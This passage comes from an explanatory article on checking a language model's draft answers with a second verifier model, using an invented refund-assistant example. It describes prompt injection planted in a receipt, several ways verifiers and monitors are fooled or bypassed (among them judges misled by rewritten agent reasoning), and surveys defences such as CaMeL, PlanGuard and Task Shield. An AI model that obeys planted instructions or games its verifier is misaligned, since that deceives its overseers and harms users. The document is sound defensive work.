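# Checking an AI model's draft answer with a second model, and choosing repair, stated uncertainty or refusal when the check fails

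## The parts of a verification pass and the two ways it errs

A verification pass checks a language model's answer before anyone receives it. One model, the generator, writes a draft, which can be an answer or a proposed action such as issuing a refund. The surrounding software holds the draft while a second model, the verifier, compares it with trusted material. The draft may then go out as written, go out changed, or be withheld. The verifier can be a different model or the same model in a fresh session, and an ordinary program can check simple matters such as format.

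Trusted context is material whose author has authority over the task or its facts. It consists of instructions from the operator (the business that runs the system) and the user, the task's stated requirements, and approved reference documents. Web pages, emails, attachments and the results of software tools are untrusted content. A model may use information from them, such as a receipt when deciding on a refund, but may not follow instructions in them. People sometimes put instructions there in the hope that a model will follow them, which is called prompt injection.

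### From draft to outcome

In this invented example, an online shop's support assistant decides refund requests. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase and lets the assistant approve up to €200 without staff sign-off. The assistant must reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with four fields: decision, amount, reason, and a message to the customer. A customer requests a €240 refund for a coffee machine he bought 24 days ago and attaches a receipt. Somebody has planted an instruction in the attachment for any model reading it to include a certain link in its reply.

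The generator's draft approves the €240 refund, tells the customer that the refund window is 60 days, and includes the link. It passes a format check because it is valid JSON with all four fields. But the approval breaks a requirement, since €240 needs sign-off. The 60-day claim is unsupported, as the policy gives 30 days. The link is there because the generator obeyed an injected instruction. The wrong window is the easiest of these errors to dismiss, because this customer is within the window either way. But a customer who keeps the message could try to return something else on day 45 and cite it as written confirmation of a 60-day window.

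The verifier's verdict is a judgement about the draft: pass or fail, preferably with the failed check and the reason. What the software then does is a separate decision. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, describe a set-up in which the same failing verdict can lead to a block, a new attempt under extra safety constraints, or a stock reply. Across systems more generally there are five outcomes:

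- Release. The draft goes out, or the action runs, as written.
- Repair. The generator changes the draft or writes a new one, and the new version goes through the check again.
- Stated uncertainty. The answer goes out with a plain statement of what the system could not confirm, for instance the date on an illegible receipt.
- Refusal. The system withholds the draft, wholly or in part, and tells the user so.
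- Escalation. The system passes the decision to a person or to a costlier check.

These outcomes can be combined. The coffee machine case probably calls for a repair (30 days, no link, decision changed to "awaiting sign-off") and then escalation to a member of staff, who decides whether to refund the €240. Flat refusal would be safe but wrong, because the policy does not rule this refund out. In general, choosing between the outcomes requires comparing the expected harm from each mistake, and that requires error rates.

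### Screening the input instead

Many systems also screen text before the generator reads it. In the shop, such a filter might spot the planted line in the receipt, but could not spot the unauthorised approval or the 60 days, because the generator produced both after the filter ran.

An input filter also can't tell whether the generator would have ignored the planted line, so it has to judge the text by how it looks. This causes false alarms on some kinds of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran injection detectors over harmless tool results, and the share they flagged ranged from none to over 90%. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of the tool results in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, although the flagged results contained no instructions. A check on the output can correct some of these false alarms. For technical documentation, which is full of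 sentences that look like commands, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that checking the response shows what the model did with them.

Jaiswal and colleagues compared input filtering and output checking directly, along with three other defences, on six small open models. Output checking let the fewest attacks through and input filtering did worst, with about 42% of attacks succeeding against one Llama model behind the filter. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the filter matched keywords and patterns, while the output check used a reasoning model. All 2,220 test prompts were also hostile, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored best. The two are better seen as serving different purposes, and a system can run both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with a probe that checks what the agent reads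 and a separate classifier that checks what it is about to do.

### Reconsidering in the same conversation

Three papers from 2023 developed and tested model-run checks of finished answers. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, August 2023) gave each finished response to a separate instance of a model and asked whether the text was harmful. On 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each generator, GPT 3.5 and Llama 2 each missed at most 4% of the harmful ones, but Llama 2 rejected between 9% and 80% of the harmless ones, depending on which model wrote the responses and whether the question came before or after the text. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, September 2023) checked facts by having one model write a draft, list questions that would test its claims, answer them in separate prompts that left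 out the draft, and then revise. On biographies, an automatic estimate of the share of stated facts that were correct rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That is about nine correct facts per biography both before and after, so the gain came from dropping false ones. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2023; formally published in 2024) had models review their answers in the same conversation with no outside feedback, which the paper called intrinsic self-correction. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school maths problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

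Huang and colleagues also ran the loop using the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a right answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions then rose to 89.7%. Part of this gain comes from the multiple-choice format, since ruling out one option makes the next guess easier. Still, the same loop had halved the model's accuracy when the model judged its own answers, which is a good argument for having something other than the generator judge them.

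A model's verdict on its own answer is unreliable partly because the answer appears in the model's own turn. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and counted how often the model still reached the right final answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own turn. Appending the word "Wait" closed most of the gap, so the models were able to correct such errors but weren't doing so. When Tsui replaced these planted errors with ones that models had actually made, and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may well have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

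A fresh session by itself may not help much. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model review them. A reviewer in a fresh session, given only the finished piece, found 27.1% of the errors, compared with 28.3% for a single review in the original session. Song also compared F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. The fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than a second review in the original session (21.7%), but its lead over the single review (27.1%) could easily be chance. The first version of the paper had claimed that the fresh session beat the single review as well. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the reported ranking held in only one run of three, and excluded another run whose records he could not verify.

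Results are much better when there is something explicit to check against. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the same-conversation experiment with five newer models and found gains on average. The largest gains came on SAT, a type of logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test. Review removed about two-thirds of the errors on these puzzles and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On tests of harder reasoning and expert knowledge, as many as 13.25% of all answers went from right to wrong. This highest rate was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of multiple-choice questions. The model had started with 35% right, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers. It also corrected nearly as many wrong answers and finished at 34.5%, so the total score shows almost none of this change.

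A verification pass is meant to make other tasks more like SAT. If the verifier has the shop's policy, it can check "60 days" against the text. Chain-of-Verification was first tested without such a document, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticises it for this because a model without external data may confirm its own wrong answers. No model has memorised a small shop's refund window, so without the policy it can only judge that 60 days sounds normal.

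### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Even with the right documents, a verifier can pass a bad draft, which is a miss, or reject a good one, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of bad drafts it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good drafts it rejects. Both rates are needed to describe a verifier, since one that passes everything has no false alarms and one that rejects everything has no misses. The base rate is the share of drafts that are bad before any check, and it depends on the generator and the task.

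Suppose the shop's assistant writes 1,000 drafts with a base rate of 10%, and the verifier has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. (Measured rates vary enormously and come with the choice of the second model.)

| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 20 (misses) | 80 | 100 |
| Good drafts | 855 | 45 (false alarms) | 900 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

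The customer cares about the column of passes. There, 20 drafts in 875 are bad, or 2.3%, against 10% with no check at all. The column of rejections is less flattering: 45 in 125, or 36%, had nothing wrong with them. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, and the two shares are

bad among passed = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f))

good among rejected = (1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + b(1 − m))

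The base rate appears in both, so the same verifier can be useful with one generator and a nuisance with another. If the shop switches to a better generator and only 10 drafts in 1,000 are bad, the verifier catches 8 of them and raises about 50 false alarms. Roughly six in seven rejections are then mistakes, even though the verifier has not changed. Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The verdicts in the table are right 935 times in 1,000, but passing every draft unread would be right 900 times.

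The shop also has to decide which drafts count as bad. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, note that whether a correct answer reached through faulty steps is an error depends on what the designer wanted. Similarly, a reply might decide the refund correctly but get the window wrong. It should count as bad, because the message is part of the product. The table counts whole drafts, so a verifier that notices the planted link but misses the €240 and the 60 days still scores a correct rejection. If the repair then removes only the link, the next check has to find the rest.

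### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Most of the literature uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but not always for the same errors. Gupta and Joshi survey work on training with automatic rewards, where a checker scores each answer and training reinforces whatever scores well. In that work, "positive" means the checker accepted the answer, so a false positive is a miss, a wrong answer that earned a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses the terms the same way. Security work treats the verifier as an alarm, so "positive" means the alarm went off. Anthropic, for example, defines the false-positive rate as the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks, and the false-negative rate as the share of dangerous ones it lets through.

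Papers define "false positive" differently, so their rates are easy to compare wrongly. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with a false positive rate of 33.6% on a set of maths problems, meaning that it accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. Phute and colleagues report 38% for Llama 2 judging GPT 3.5's responses with the question placed after the text, meaning that Llama 2 would have blocked 38% of the harmless responses. Song counts each review comment that matches none of the planted errors as a false positive, though some of those comments may have pointed at real flaws that nobody planted.

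Below, a miss is a bad draft that the verifier accepts, and a false alarm is a good draft that it rejects, even where a source's terms differ.

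## What to show the verifier and what to keep from it

Untrusted content can sway a verifier, but it also holds much of the evidence. The planted line in the customer's receipt worked because the generator read it. If the verifier reads the receipt too, that line, or another aimed at verifiers, may lead it to pass a bad draft. Without the receipt, though, the verifier can't check whether the customer paid €240 or €24 for the coffee machine.

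How much it matters what the verifier sees depends on the check. A verifier needs only the refund policy and the customer's request to find all three errors in the shop's draft. But it can't confirm the price or the date of purchase without the receipt, and the refund depends on both.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's Chrome browser has an agent that clicks and types on websites for the user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, announced on 8 December 2025 that a second model, the User Alignment Critic, would check the agent's actions. The check has five steps:

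1. The planner, a Gemini model, reads the user's request and the web page, and proposes an action such as adding a T-shirt to the shopping cart.
2. The Critic receives metadata about the action, meaning a description of it, and none of the unfiltered page content.
3. It judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and approves or vetoes it.
4. If it approves, the browser carries out the action. If it vetoes, it sends feedback to the planner, which draws up a new plan.
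5. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

Parker grants that the Critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job is also simpler. He claims that nobody can poison it "directly" from the web, but the planner has read the page, so an attacker who has taken control of the planner can still have some influence over the metadata. How much depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't list. An attacker could fit a much longer message into text typed into a form than into the name of a button. Web addresses can also carry private data out of the browser, so an ordinary program in Chrome lets the model write only known public addresses. The agent should also ask the user's permission before making payments or sending messages.

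The announcement doesn't report how often the Critic passes a hijacked action or vetoes a harmless one. Neither does *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), which describes the same metadata-only Critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature.

Showing the verifier only metadata works better for checking actions than for checking answers. In the shop, a verifier given the sign-off limit could check a refund from "approve refund, €240" alone. But the 60-day error is in the wording of the message, so a verifier shown only "send message to customer" will always miss it.

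### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Parker credits two earlier designs that separate the model reading untrusted text from the model deciding what to do. Willison (2023) proposed the first in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In this design, a privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them.

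Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. On a command from the privileged model, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The quarantined model summarises it, and the controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it to the user. The privileged model receives only the two names. Willison allowed the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model only if a program can confirm that it is one of a fixed set of categories, since a category name can't contain an instruction.

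In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this pattern and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in meeting notes. The plan is safe because the privileged model makes it without seeing the notes. But the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes, and planted text there can make it return an attacker's address, so the assistant follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

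CaMeL has the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the software running the program labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy uses these labels to allow or deny the call. An address taken from an email carries the email's label, so the system can ask the user before sending anything there. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that, on AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than several simpler defences, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. However, somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Users also tire of frequent approval requests, as the CaMeL researchers acknowledge, and then tend to approve everything.

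Willison likes CaMeL partly because it does not add another model to watch the first. He argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. The same objection applies to any verifier that is itself a model, which is a good reason to use ordinary programs for every check they can make. However, a label showing where a value came from can't establish whether a sentence about the refund window is true.

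### Comparing actions with a plan

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, built the separation into a verification pass. Their system, published in April 2026, has a planner that receives the user's instruction and the definitions of the available tools, and nothing else. The planner lists the actions it expects, each with its parameters. The agent then works as usual, untrusted content included, while the software intercepts each tool call and compares it with the list:

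- If the tool and its parameters match an entry exactly, the call passes.
- If the tool isn't on the list, the software blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the parameters differ, a model judges whether the difference is harmless. The planner may have written "last_week" where the agent wrote "lastweek".

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injection cases. PlanGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.49%. The starting rate is high because they told the agent to execute any command it found in a tool's output. They did this so that the agent's own caution would not hide the effect of the defence, but nobody would deploy an agent with that instruction.

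The 0% result is also weak evidence of how well the model judge works, because the rules reached 0% without it. On their own, the rules block anything short of an exact match, which led to false-alarm rates of 27% and 38% on the benchmark's two parts. Adding the judge cut these to 0.97% and 3.28%, so it is clearly good at letting harmless differences through. It is less certain that the judge can spot a hijacked parameter. InjecAgent has 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, so most attacks probably called a tool that wasn't on the list, and the rule would have blocked those before they reached the judge.

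PlanGuard also has the least information for checking hijacked parameters. Gong and Deng give the example "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can predict a payment, but it can't determine the amount or the payee without the email. The same problem arose with Bob's address, and it arises in the shop, where an isolated planner can predict a refund from "refund my coffee machine" but can't determine whether €240 is the right sum.

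### Should the verifier read the generator's reasoning?

PlanGuard's judge reads the user's instruction, the planner's list, the proposed action, and the reasoning the agent wrote before choosing that action. Including the reasoning weakens the isolation, because the agent may have written it after reading the untrusted content. Gong and Deng consider an attacker who gets the agent to put a message for the judge in a tool's parameters, and they reply that a date or currency field would usually reject the extra text. That reply doesn't cover the reasoning, which is free text with no required format.

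Reasoning can mislead a judge by sounding right, even when it contains no message addressed to the judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that, in 800 records of agents doing web tasks, rewriting the agents' reasoning while leaving their actions and observations unchanged raised the judges' miss rates by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style, and neither better prompts nor more computing time for the judge fully solved the problem. The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to PlanGuard, because judging whether a task succeeded is different from judging whether a parameter is harmless. But PlanGuard probably shares the weakness, since its judge can also accept an explanation where it needs evidence.

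There is still a good argument for showing the verifier the reasoning. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) point out in *LlamaFirewall* that agents often state their intentions openly, for instance that they are transferring money because of instructions on a website. A verifier that doesn't see the reasoning will miss these statements.

One way to keep most of the benefit is to use the reasoning only as evidence against a draft. The verifier first judges the draft without seeing the reasoning. If the draft passes, a second check reads the reasoning and may change the pass to a fail. A draft that fails the first check stays failed. This requires an extra model call, and the verifier will wrongly flag some harmless oddities that the reasoning would have explained.

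### AlignmentCheck and Task Shield

Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta developed the verifier AlignmentCheck, which Meta released in April 2025. After each action, it receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the latest action. It does not receive tool results directly, because text planted in them could manipulate the verifier as well as the agent. The researchers accept that some risk remains and also recommend scanning the inputs for known attack patterns. They prompt the verifier to let an action through when in doubt.

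On recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, AlignmentCheck cut attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, so roughly one in six successful attacks still got through. The miss rate was similar on Meta's own test, where the same verifier model caught over 83% of hijacked runs. The false-alarm rate varied more. It was 2.5% on Meta's test, but on AgentDojo false alarms stopped nearly 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, reducing the share of harmless tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%. This may be partly because the verifier checks every action, and one false alarm anywhere stops the run.

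*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, December 2024) takes the opposite approach and lets the verifier read everything, including tool results. The verifier extracts each instruction, whoever wrote it, and scores from 0 to 1 how much that instruction contributes to each of the user's goals. An instruction whose scores add up to zero counts as misaligned. The software blocks misaligned tool calls. If a tool result contains a misaligned instruction, the agent receives the result with a warning and a reminder of the user's goals.

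A verifier may need to read tool results because they sometimes define the task. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", and the list contains an electricity bill and groceries. A verifier that has seen the list can tell that paying the bill is part of the task. AlignmentCheck would have to rely on the agent's reasoning to know this. But if someone else can add an item to the list, that item will also seem to serve the user's goal.

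With GPT-4o as both agent and verifier, Task Shield cut attack success on AgentDojo from 47.69% to 2.07% under the strongest of three attacks. The agent completed 69.79% of user tasks under attack, up from 50.08% without the shield, and its results with no attack improved slightly. (The 2.07% isn't comparable with AlignmentCheck's 2.9%, because the agents and their attack success rates before any defence were different.) The verifier worked well against these attacks despite reading untrusted content, but they were standard attacks written to hijack the agent. The main danger of exposing a verifier to such content is an attack adapted to the verifier itself, which Jia and colleagues list as a weakness of their design and which remains largely untested here.

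All four systems, from the Critic to Task Shield, judge an action mainly by the user's goal. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but it would not work for the shop, because the customer wants €240 and approving it fully serves his goal. Jia and colleagues note that an operator's instructions can also set objectives, but leave them out of the main analysis. The shop's verifier needs the refund policy at least as much as the customer's request. Showing it the policy involves no trade-off, since the shop wrote the policy.

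### How much an abridged record costs

A verifier may see only part of the record because some text is withheld for safety, because a long history costs money to read, or because a helper agent often returns only its result to the agent that gave it the work. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how often correct verdicts stay correct after such cuts.

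Seven models judged each of 2,203 cases from four sets of recorded agent runs, first with the benchmark's original record and then with an abridged one. Nothing was rerun, so the right answer stayed the same. Abridging the record by putting several steps behind one summary action turned 31.0% of the verdicts that had been right on the original record into a wrong verdict or no verdict. The figure was 30.9% for hiding the steps of a delegated task and 20.3% for replacing the earlier history with a marker.

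The verifier's method strongly affected whether it gave a wrong verdict or none. When one summary action stood for several steps, verifiers that judged in a single pass lost 16.4% of their correct verdicts, and nearly all of these became wrong verdicts. Verifiers that first had to name their evidence and assess whether it was enough lost 34.5%, with 10.6% becoming wrong verdicts and the other 24.0% becoming no verdict. The second method is safer if the software sends cases without a verdict to a person, which takes more staff time, but far worse if the software treats a missing verdict as approval.

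Missing evidence explains only part of the loss. In a smaller experiment with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same abridged record recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the lost verdicts. Some of the original verdicts were probably lucky as well. On ATBench, a set of agent safety records, single-pass verifiers mostly scored 55% to 62% even with the original record, and guessing between two answers would score 50%. So the 31% overstates what abridging alone does to a competent verifier.

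The evidence still matters a great deal. In the main experiment, restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5% of lost verdicts and changed only 5.2% of those that had survived its removal. The smaller experiment also tested restoring only the names and order of the tools, without their parameters or results. This recovered between 34.0% and 53.9%, compared with 73.6% to 82.5% for the exact record. This partial record is close to a metadata-only view, and testing it is the closest these studies come to measuring what such a view loses.

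The shop's verifier judged 935 of 1,000 drafts correctly. If an abridged record reduced that number by 16.4%, the verifier would misjudge about 150 more drafts, which is more than the 100 bad drafts it is there to find. The shop's drafts are simpler than the runs in the study, so the real loss could be much smaller. But error rates measured with the full record won't hold for a verifier that is given less in use, so the shop should measure them with the inputs it plans to supply.

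### Inputs for the refund case

The shop can recover most of the evidence in the receipt without showing the receipt's text to the verifier, by using Willison's exception for verifiable output. A separate model with no tools reads the receipt and returns a date and a total, and a program confirms that one is a date and the other a number. Neither value can contain an instruction. Either could still be false, because the receipt may be forged or the planted text may have misled the model that read it. If the shop has its own record of the order, the date and price there are better evidence, but a note the customer typed in that record remains untrusted.

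Text planted in the receipt can still reach the verifier even if the receipt is withheld, because the generator can copy it into the draft, which the verifier has to read. Willison warned in 2023 that when a model reads untrusted text, its output may carry the same injection, or a modified one, to the next model. In the refund case the copied text is a link, but it could also be a sentence meant for the verifier. The draft's "reason" field is an obvious place for such a sentence, and withholding the generator's private reasoning wouldn't remove it.

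The shop can narrow this route but can't close it, since the wording of the reply is part of what needs checking. A program can remove any link that isn't on the shop's list, record the removal as a failed check, and require the decision field to hold one of a few fixed values. The verifier's prompt can present the rest of the draft as text under review, whose claims need support from somewhere else. That gives the following division of inputs:

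| Input | Does the verifier see it? | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy and the shop's instructions to the assistant | Yes, in full | Instruction; also evidence for any claim about the policy |
| Customer's request | Yes | Instruction about what he wants, within the shop's rules; his account of the purchase proves nothing by itself |
| Date and price in the shop's order record | Yes | Evidence |
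| Date and total extracted from the receipt | Yes, in fixed formats | Evidence, weaker than the order record |
| Full text of the receipt, including the planted line | No | Neither |
| Generator's private reasoning | Not in the first check; a second check may use it to reject a draft | Evidence against the draft only |
| Links in the draft | No; a program checks them first | Neither |
| Rest of the draft, including its "reason" field | Yes, marked as text under review | Neither; it is the thing being judged |

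## Turning instructions and task requirements into checks

The shop still has to decide what to ask its verifier about the draft. Models answer a list of narrow questions more reliably than the single question "Does this draft follow the instructions?" In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models rank several responses to the same instruction, then compared the rankings with human labels. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means the order is reversed. GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 when it judged each requirement on a list and 0.270 when it compared whole responses. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.572 and 0.513, respectively.

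### Splitting an instruction into requirements

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used lists of requirements to score responses in training. Each requirement is a yes-or-no question about a response, and the response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. So the list has to include everything that matters and nothing the instruction doesn't imply. They also wanted each question to be objective and cover a single aspect.

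Suppose the shop's instructions include the sentence "Approve refunds up to €200 within 30 days of purchase, get sign-off for larger ones, and explain the outcome to the customer." A single question about this sentence would cover a date, a limit, a procedure and the quality of an explanation. If the answer were no, nobody would know which part had failed. Splitting the instruction gives separate questions, such as "Did the customer buy the item no more than 30 days before the request?"

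Viswanathan and colleagues compared two ways of getting a model to write a list of requirements from an instruction. The direct method shows the model the instruction and asks for the requirements. The other method collects responses of varying quality, then asks the model to list the ways they could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the lists based on responses scored 90.0 for covering one aspect per question, against 68.0 for the direct lists. They also scored higher for completeness (82.0 against 74.0), but when GPT-4o rated 500 pairs of lists for completeness, the direct lists scored higher (69.2 against 64.8). The lists based on responses were preferred overall in both evaluations.

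The second method would help the shop, because few people reading its instructions would think to check whether the message gives the right refund window, but a draft that says 60 days makes the need for that check obvious. However, past failures suggest checks only for the kinds of failure somebody has already seen. Viswanathan and colleagues had this problem when models trained on the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They then added to every list a general requirement that the response directly address the request without off-topic material.

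Having a model reword the requirements until several verifiers agree may not bring their verdicts closer to people's judgments. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested clarification without human labels and found that it made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. The shop should therefore test any new wording on drafts that its own staff have judged.

### Sorting requirements between code and a model

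Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write a checking program for a requirement only when the model was highly confident that code could test it exactly. Code is better at questions such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, which models often get wrong. A model scored every requirement, and if a requirement also had a program, they averaged the program's result with the model's score.

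The model's confidence can be misplaced. In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. The program gave a garbled response containing scraps of several languages 100 out of 100, while the model judge gave it 0. The program was probably testing whether the text was in Spanish, which is hard to do exactly. Averaging the two scores gives 50, which may be good enough for ranking responses in training. But a verification pass has to release the draft or hold it, so if it uses both kinds of check on a requirement, the draft should have to pass both.

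Some requirements look exact but are hard to test because the program can't find the relevant text. Wen and colleagues give the example of ten titles with no more than eight words each. Counting words is easy, but the program first has to identify which parts of the response are titles. The shop's JSON format avoids much of this difficulty because the decision and the amount have their own fields. The refund window has no field because it appears in the message to the customer. A program could search for "60 days", but it would miss "two months" and might wrongly flag a sentence about a 60-day warranty.

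Applied to the refund draft, the rule gives six checks for code and four for a model:

| Requirement | Source | Checked by | Verdict on the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply a single JSON object with the four required fields, each once, and no others? | Shop's instructions | Code | Pass |
| Is the decision one of the permitted values? | Shop's instructions | Code | Pass |
| If the decision is to approve, did the customer buy the item no more than 30 days before the request? | Policy, order record | Code | Pass: 24 days |
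| Is the amount no more than the customer paid? | Order record | Code | Pass: €240 |
| If the amount is over €200, is the decision something other than "approve"? | Shop's instructions | Code | Fail |
| Are all links on the shop's list? | Shop's instructions | Code | Fail |
| Does everything the message says about the policy agree with the policy? | Policy | Model | Fail: 60 days |
| Does the message give the same decision and amount as the other fields? | Shop's instructions | Model | Pass |
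| Does the "reason" field give a reason that the policy recognises? | Policy | Model | Pass |
| Does the message answer the customer's request without irrelevant material? | Customer's request, shop's instructions | Model | Pass |

Two of the requirements begin with "if". Their checks pass when the condition doesn't hold, so a €50 refund passes the sign-off check. The check on policy statements is broader than the others because a message may make several claims, and each needs comparing with the policy.

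### Why a valid schema doesn't make a valid answer

A schema describes the fields that a JSON object must have and the type of value in each. The refund draft satisfies the shop's schema and still breaks three requirements. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, measured how much a check can miss if it only looks for the required fields. He used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately faulty inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts. The JSON test had 500 incorrect tool calls for simple tasks such as scheduling an event or sending an email. Ray then added checks one at a time:

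| Checks in use | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required keys (field names) are present | 437 |
| The tool name is also right | 374 |
| The argument values are also right | 187 |
| There are also no extra keys | 124 |
| There are also no duplicate keys | 62 |
| The output is also exactly one JSON object | 0 |

The last check requires the output to be one JSON object with nothing around it, but the object doesn't have to match a reference answer character for character. A laxer program would extract an object from surrounding prose. The duplicate-key check matters because two programs may handle repeated fields differently. If a refund had two "amount" fields, the checker might read €24 and the payment system €240.

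Checking the argument values made the biggest difference. A schema of fields and types can't check them because it doesn't contain the right values for the case. Ray's program had the correct call to compare with, but the shop has no correct answer for a new request, so it has to take the right values from the order record and the policy, as the table of requirements does.

These counts probably show how many kinds of fault each check covers, so they shouldn't be used to predict how often real assistants make each error. Ray lists eight kinds of fault, and each added check removed about an eighth of the calls, except the check on values, which removed three-eighths. The set contained no correct calls, so we can't tell from the final zero how many correct calls the strict program would reject.

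Ray tested jsonschema, a widely available validator, on 80 wrong calls. It accepted none of them, but it also couldn't parse any of them. Ray treats this as a failure to handle the format and recommends counting parsing errors separately from real rejections.

### Checking programs written by models

The shop could ask a model to write its six programs. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested how well this works on 222 tasks from six sets of agent tests. For each task, a model received the same instructions and environment as somebody doing the task, and wrote a program to pass or fail any proposed solution. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included standard solutions, valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes, and attempts to fool the checker.

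All 19 models wrote programs that were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. The programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of bad solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of good ones. They explicitly failed most of the good solutions they didn't accept, and gave no verdict on some because they crashed or ran out of time. GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score, but its programs still failed to accept about a third of good solutions.

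Most of these false alarms came from programs that rejected every solution. In detailed records for nine of the models, such programs accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of the false alarms. Of 222 programs in a separate batch by GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 rejected everything, depending on the settings, and produced over 93% of the false alarms. By a rough calculation, the remaining programs wrongly rejected only a few per cent of good solutions. So a model-written checker tends to be either fairly good or useless, and testing it on one known good draft is enough to identify a useless one.

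The models could test their programs on solutions of their own before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs to find out why this hadn't helped. Eight had never accepted a complete good solution in testing, but the models submitted them anyway. One of these checked a credit-card task against a list of permitted tools. The list left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so the program rejected all nine good solutions. The other eight programs had accepted at least one good solution, but only solutions that happened to satisfy the faulty check. The researchers chose these 16 to explain failures, so the even split may not hold in general.

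The shop's programs may be easier to write than most of these. Programs that checked tool calls accepted 79.2% of good solutions on average. Those that checked code changes accepted 40.2%, and those that judged tasks by what the agent did or the resulting state of the system accepted 27.7%. A refund decision in four JSON fields is closest to a tool call. Still, the shop should test each program on several different good drafts, including a refund of exactly €200, a purchase exactly 30 days old, and an amount written as "240.00" instead of "240". It should also test each program on drafts that break one requirement each.

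Checks written by people can also be faulty. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because the original benchmarks had faults, mostly in the checkers. For 35 of the dropped tasks, the checker counted skipped tests as passed. The shop could use one of their methods for finding weak test sets. They removed or weakened one check in a program, then made sure that at least one test case got a different verdict. If no verdict changes when the shop removes its €200 check, its test drafts don't cover that limit.

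### Revising checks from their mistakes

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, gave models the evidence that Yin and colleagues withheld. Their system starts with drafts that already have labels of good or bad, and a model writes several small sets of Python checks. It then repeats a cycle:

1. The software runs a set of checks on the labelled drafts and collects its misses and false alarms.
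2. A model reads examples of both and diagnoses which checks are too loose, too strict or missing.
3. A second call to the model writes up to three revised sets.
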